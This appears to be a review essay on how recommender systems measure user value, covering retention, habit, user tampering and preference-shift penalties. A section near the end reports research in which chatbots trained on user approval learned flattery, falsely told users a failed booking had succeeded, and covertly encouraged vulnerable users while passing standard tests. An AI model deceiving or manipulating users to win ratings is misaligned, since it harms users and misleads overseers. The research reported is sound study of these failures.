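| Extra visits per day | Moreish session | Valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
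| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. Each item has a known list of numbers describing it, and the model averages these lists over the session. It then multiplies the average by one list that describes what hooks this user and another that describes what she values. Fitting the model to her visits gives estimates of both lists, and the platform can then rank items using only the list that describes what she values.

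Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of values fits a given pattern of visits, so enough data will reveal both lists. The reason is that two curves that fade at different rates can add up to a given total in only one way. The proof needs some conditions:

- The two effects must fade at different rates.
- The sessions must be varied enough to separate the effects of all the item features.
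- There must be some period in which the user would see the same items whenever she arrived.
- What the user sees must not depend on when she visited before.

Real recommenders violate the last condition, since they choose items partly in response to recent visits.

The team tested the method only on data generated by the model itself. It recovered the two lists accurately when β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, but not when β₁ and β₂ were equal. Ranking by estimated value achieved the highest possible benefit, while ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness lost almost half of it, even when value and moreishness conflicted only slightly. The simulations used up to about a million visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take more than 270 years to make that many visits, so a platform would have to pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests.

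The theorem shows that the data can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but equating the slow effect with value is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they recognise that users may keep returning even when their long-term goals are not met. They also warn against maximising the number of visits, because a platform could do that with very moreish sessions.

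### Predicting outcomes that arrive late

Netflix and Spotify sell subscriptions, so keeping subscribers matters greatly to them, but they may not learn whether a subscriber stays until months after a recommendation. Researchers at both companies have worked on predicting such late outcomes from early behaviour, so that a recommender can learn from the predictions without waiting for the outcomes.

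An analyst uses past data to learn how early signals relate to the late outcome, then applies this relationship to the early signals in a new experiment. Suppose that 80% of users who are active on at least four days in their first week still subscribe after three months, compared with 50% of other users. A new reward raises the share of active users from 50% to 60%. Predicted retention then rises from 65% to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

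This prediction is correct only if the early signals capture everything about the new reward that affects retention:

P(stays | early signals, reward) = P(stays | early signals)

Once we know a user's early signals, also knowing which reward she had must not improve our prediction of whether she will stay. Statisticians call early signals that satisfy this condition a surrogate. The relationship between early signals and staying in the past data must also hold in the new experiment.

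Suppose the new reward makes people more active by favouring serials with a cliffhanger in every episode, and many viewers later tire of them. If retention falls by five points among both active and inactive users, overall retention is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 45% = 63%. Retention has then fallen by two points, although the surrogate predicted a gain of three. The condition can also fail because of confounding, for example if free time makes people both more active and more likely to stay.

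A platform can check whether the condition holds for a new reward by comparing predicted and actual effects in earlier experiments that ran long enough to observe the late outcome. Logs from before the experiment can't show this. The condition failed in the reversals at YouTube and Facebook, where early activity predicted the wrong direction of change. Some signals may be safer than others. Participants in the workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues found that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a longer comment, tended to matter more for long-term retention. YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time fits this pattern, as it lowered clicks at first and raised retention later.

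### How much use comes from habit

Even a perfect estimate of retention measures value only if people return because they value the service. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment that measured two other reasons people return. One is habit formation, where using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, which leads people to use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

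In 2020, economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then assigned two treatments at random, independently of each other.

The first treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. The apps had not become worse, so much of the earlier use must have come from habits formed by using them.

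The second treatment let people set daily time limits that they usually could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who would give up money to limit their own use evidently don't consider all of that use worthwhile.

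Allcott and colleagues then combined the results in an economic model and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This is larger than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because using an app less also weakens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade, and the volunteers may not be typical. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population made the effect larger.

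Participants also varied widely around the average. According to a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants in *Digital addiction* and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that maximises use has the most to gain from the second group, whose use is the least reliable guide to what they value.

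The experiment measured minutes of use rather than retention, and it took place before short videos had spread to most of these services. It still casts doubt on methods that treat returning as evidence of value. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the slowly fading effect represents value. But the habit in this experiment was still visible in the second three-week period after the payments ended, so a model of visits could easily misclassify habit as value.

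The Retentive Relevance question has a similar weakness, because it asks users to predict their behaviour rather than say whether they approve of it. Someone who expects to scroll again tomorrow but wishes she wouldn't can truthfully answer "very likely". Participants in the addiction study underestimated their future use by only about 4% on average, yet about 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth.

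A randomised experiment can correctly show that optimising for a new reward brings more people back, but not whether they return because they value the recommendations or out of habit.

This evidence does not show that people would be better off without social media. The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cites estimates that each large platform gives its users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Paying people to cut their use improved an index of wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Habits can also be good for people, for example when they reflect learning. Most people probably return for good reasons but stay longer or come more often than they would like. If so, quitting altogether is a more reliable signal than small changes in use.

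### When users have nowhere else to go

People also return because the alternatives are worse. If a rival app closes, more people return, although the platform has done nothing for them.

In a randomised experiment, users in both groups have the same alternatives, so the alternatives don't favour either reward. But they do make retention an insensitive measure. Suppose an average visit is worth 5 to the user under one reward and 3 under another. If her best alternative is worth 1, she returns under both, and the experiment finds no difference. If it is worth 4, she leaves under the worse reward. Retention will therefore miss even large losses on a service that people can't easily replace, such as one all their friends use. Friends also affect one another's use, and Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse draws in others, self-control problems will increase total use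 by more than the paper estimates.

### Combining returns with other evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether engagement reflects satisfaction, rather than optimising for survey answers directly, because there are too few answers to judge every change. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. A platform could check retention the same way, by taking its last fifty long experiments and comparing each one's effect on return visits with its effect on survey answers, after correcting for who responded.

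The platform could also offer the time limits from the addiction study to a random sample of users under each reward. If a new reward brings people back more often and more of them choose to limit their use, habit or impulse is a more likely explanation than value. If return visits rise and demand for limits stays flat or falls, the case for the reward is stronger. Allcott and colleagues helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal use, and they expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The platform would therefore need to give both groups the same help setting limits.

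## When the system changes the user or the answers

Every correction so far treats what a user wants as fixed while the platform measures it. But recommendations can change people's tastes, and a system trained on the results may learn to raise its reward by changing users instead of serving them better. It can also affect their answers directly, for example by misleading them about how well it has done.

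### Making users easier to satisfy

Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and a recommender will show her 30 posts. If it always picks the post she is most likely to click on, it shows only left-wing posts and gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Now suppose each right-wing post she sees hardens her views, multiplying her chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1, up to a limit of 75%. A recommender that plans ahead will start with seven right-wing posts. These bring 0.7 clicks on average but raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

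The second recommender gets 50% more clicks and would win an A/B test. It can do this with perfectly accurate estimates of what she will click on, so weighting has no bias to remove. Adding survey answers to the reward wouldn't help either if her new views also made her rate left-wing posts more highly.

The example simplifies a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call the strategy user tampering and explain it with a causal graph, which in simplified form looks like this:

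```
recommendation ----> recorded behaviour ----> reward
       |                     ^
       v                     |
  user's tastes -------------+
  (not recorded)
```

Designers want the system to earn its reward along the top path, by finding items the user will like, but it can also earn reward along the lower path, by changing what she likes. Redesigning the logs can't remove the lower path, because what people read affects their tastes and their tastes affect what they click on. A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to change tastes, though it may do so by accident. Any recommender that counts later rewards, as the REINFORCE systems at Google do, has this incentive in principle.

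A system can have an incentive to tamper with users' tastes without acting on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define a system as actually tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes.

They tested this on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received one point per click. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Its inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, but they did not include the fact that opposing posts polarised users.

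The system learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed her leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing posts until about halfway, and mostly left-wing posts after that. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom opposing posts did not affect, got posts that suited him. The system also used this strategy on four users who were not in the training data.

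Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. Their result shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit such an effect, but not that real feeds have one strong enough to exploit. They also tried a simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned nearly as much reward as the standard algorithm, which suggests that a platform could avoid deliberate tampering and lose little reward. But about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side, so it also unintentionally polarised users to some extent.

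### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

A platform could try to predict how a new recommender would change its users before launching it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this from ordinary logs:

1. Train a model that takes the items a user has seen and chosen so far and estimates her current tastes. Nobody can observe tastes, so the model learns by predicting her next choice, using an assumed formula for how tastes lead to choices.
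2. Simulate the new recommender. Let it pick some items, use the model to predict what the user would choose, add that choice to her history and repeat.
3. Compare the tastes she ends up with to a baseline that represents acceptable change.
4. Train the recommender on a reward that also counts how much she would have valued its recommendations with the baseline tastes.

The new reward adds the value a user currently places on an item to the values she would place on it under two baselines, her original tastes and the tastes she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. Suppose a feed has made her value political posts at 9, when she originally valued them at 3 and would value them at 4 after a random feed. She now values cooking posts at 5, but originally valued them at 6 and would also value them at 6 after a random feed. Political posts win on her current tastes alone, but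 the three values add up to 16 for politics and 17 for cooking, so the new reward favours cooking.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards what the feed shows them. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by pushing people towards those tastes. The table shows the total value, over a session, that users placed on the items they chose.

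| Valued by | Considers only the next choice | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with baselines in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have seen no value in the recommended items when they started. Adding the baselines to the reward fixed this. The paper calls the loss in engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with ordinary planning.

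These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A platform would have to train and evaluate them with the model from step 1, which can be wrong. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the ordinary planner's three values totalled 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. With the baselines in the reward, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly underestimated the manipulative recommender's harm.

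The choice of baseline is harder to defend than the estimation. If the baseline is the user's initial tastes, the platform will penalise a feed that teaches her to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with someone who could consider everything available and choose freely, but no such data exist, so they use the random feed. A random feed also influences people's tastes, so if most uploads are celebrity gossip, the baseline reflects how tastes change when a person sees mostly gossip. The researchers accept that their baselines will penalise some harmless changes, and treat a large departure from a baseline as a reason to investigate.

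### Evidence from real users

Both of these studies used only simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence happens in practice. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that recommendations change what people seek out. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised experiment at Spotify, in which some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to and others got the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation made people listen to more podcasts but a narrower range of them. It also changed the kinds of content they looked for on their own.

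This last result could mean that their tastes changed, or only that they discovered podcasts they would have liked all along. Allcott and colleagues' experiment on app habits also suggests that using apps can change what people want. Neither experiment tested whether a recommender learns to change people because doing so raises the score it is trained to maximise.

A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a recommender that plans ahead or one that doesn't, then showing both groups the same random selection of items several months later. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders must have changed users' tastes or what users knew about.

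### Repetition and acquired tastes

Changing someone's tastes can also be good for them, and a recommender can fail by not doing it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the economist Samsun Knight summarises a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He assumes that people enjoy a style of music more as they get used to it, up to a point, and then tire of it.

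Suppose a listener rates any style of music 2 out of 10 when it is new to her, 8 when she has heard a moderate amount of it and 3 when she has heard too much. A platform plays her almost nothing but funk, which she now rates 3. It tries hip-hop twice, and she rates it 2. The platform predicts both ratings exactly, and it keeps playing funk because she rates it higher. If it played a moderate amount of each, she would rate both 8.

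Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the platform's recommendations keep producing the data that justify them. More accurate surveys would not help, since the listener's answers are already accurate. The error is treating those answers as facts about funk and hip-hop when they depend on what the platform has been playing.

*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two kinds of recommender in the model. One counts the effects of familiarity as quality and eventually stops trying anything new. It can also alternate between a good item that people are sick of and a mediocre one, without learning that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again. The other accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term, so it stops recommending new styles before people have learned to like them. Knight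 argues that real platforms have this problem because their experiments run for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years.

Salvador (2026) reports in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that, in 1,000 simulated trials, moderate errors in the recommender's predictions improved listeners' long-term satisfaction by exposing them to unfamiliar styles and giving them a break from their favourites. Too much error made listeners worse off, and Salvador notes that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead.

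The model is theoretical and uses no data from real subscribers. Some live tests suggest that people welcome more variety than they usually get. According to Salvador, a new podcast recommender at Spotify raised listening outside users' habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports that recommendations chosen to arouse curiosity increased engagement over a video platform's existing system. Neither result shows that precise recommendations make people tire of what they like over a period of years. Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human editors, and tracking how quickly listeners get bored.

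Knight's remedy partly conflicts with the warning about user tampering. He wants platforms to look further ahead so that they have a reason to invest in tastes that take time to develop, but looking further ahead also rewards a system for polarising people. Knight can recommend a longer view because his model measures success by the listener's enjoyment over her lifetime of listening, whereas a real platform would be maximising later clicks or survey answers. The choice of baseline also matters. A penalty based on the listener's original tastes would discourage the platform from introducing her to hip-hop, while one based on a random feed might not, because a random feed would include some hip-hop.

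### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies that train chatbots on users' approval face the same problem, and a chatbot has more ways to influence its ratings because it writes everything the user reads. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

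OpenAI's offline tests had looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The company hasn't shown how much of the flattery came from the ratings, since it changed several things at once.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, despite earlier safety training. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. She couldn't see the error, so she gave the model a good rating. Her tastes had not changed, but the rating no longer measured how well the model had served her.

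In another setting, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would approve of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A satisfaction survey of 2,500 users would include about 50 of these users, and they would report being satisfied. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

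Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another language model worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. These experiments involved no real people, so they show what such training can produce but not how often it happens.

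### Letting users say what they want

If behaviour and ratings can both mislead, a platform could let users describe what they want. In October 2026, Facebook introduced controls that accept requests in users' own words. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), users can add topics to a list, or mark a post as interesting or uninteresting and say why. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations change within the same session. Facebook combines the text with everything else it has inferred about the user. Kumari's *Tired of AI slop?* (2026) points out that users can influence the feed this way, but the ranking system still determines what they see.

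Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, considers requests that conflict with what the user does next. The outcome depends on whether the platform treats the request as one more signal or as a rule. Suppose a user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the platform subtracts 0.2 from their scores. A disaster video with a score of 0.5 drops to 0.3, below other videos at 0.4. Then she watches several reports about a nearby flood. The predicted score for disaster videos rises to 0.7, or 0.5 after the subtraction, and they return to the top of her feed although she never withdrew her request. A rule excluding disaster videos would have prevented this, but it would also have hidden the flood reports she needed.

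Existing tools differ in how firm they are and how long they last:

- Requests to "Dear Algo", a similar feature on Meta's app Threads, last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.
- Meta's *User Control* describes an option to stop suggested posts for 30 days and a list of words that hides any post containing them.
- TikTok's topic controls reduce a subject but don't eliminate it, as Trattner notes.
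- Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but then starts learning from their behaviour again, so an unwanted topic can come back.

Trattner argues that if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month unless she changes it herself, while a request to "show less" can adapt to what she does. This seems right, because behaviour can't show whether she has changed her mind or given in to an impulse. When her behaviour starts to contradict a request, a platform could also ask whether she still wants it. European guidelines for protecting minors already recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

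A written request also gives the platform a dated record of what the user wanted, which it could use as a baseline for detecting later changes in her tastes. But the recommenders she used for years before writing the request have already influenced that baseline. A listener who has never learned to enjoy hip-hop, for instance, is unlikely to ask for it.

There is little public evidence on how many people use these tools or whether they benefit. Trattner suggests checking whether excluded topics come back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Measuring satisfaction would be harder, because if 3% of users write a request and it raises their satisfaction by five percentage points, average satisfaction rises by only 0.15 points, too little for most experiments to detect. Comparing people who write requests with people who don't would bring back selection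 bias, since dissatisfied users may be more likely to write one. A platform could instead tell users that requests may take up to two weeks to work, act on a random half immediately and delay the rest. It could then survey both halves before the delay ended, and everyone in the comparison would have written a request. This test would miss people who never open the settings, whose feeds would still depend on what the platform infers from their behaviour.
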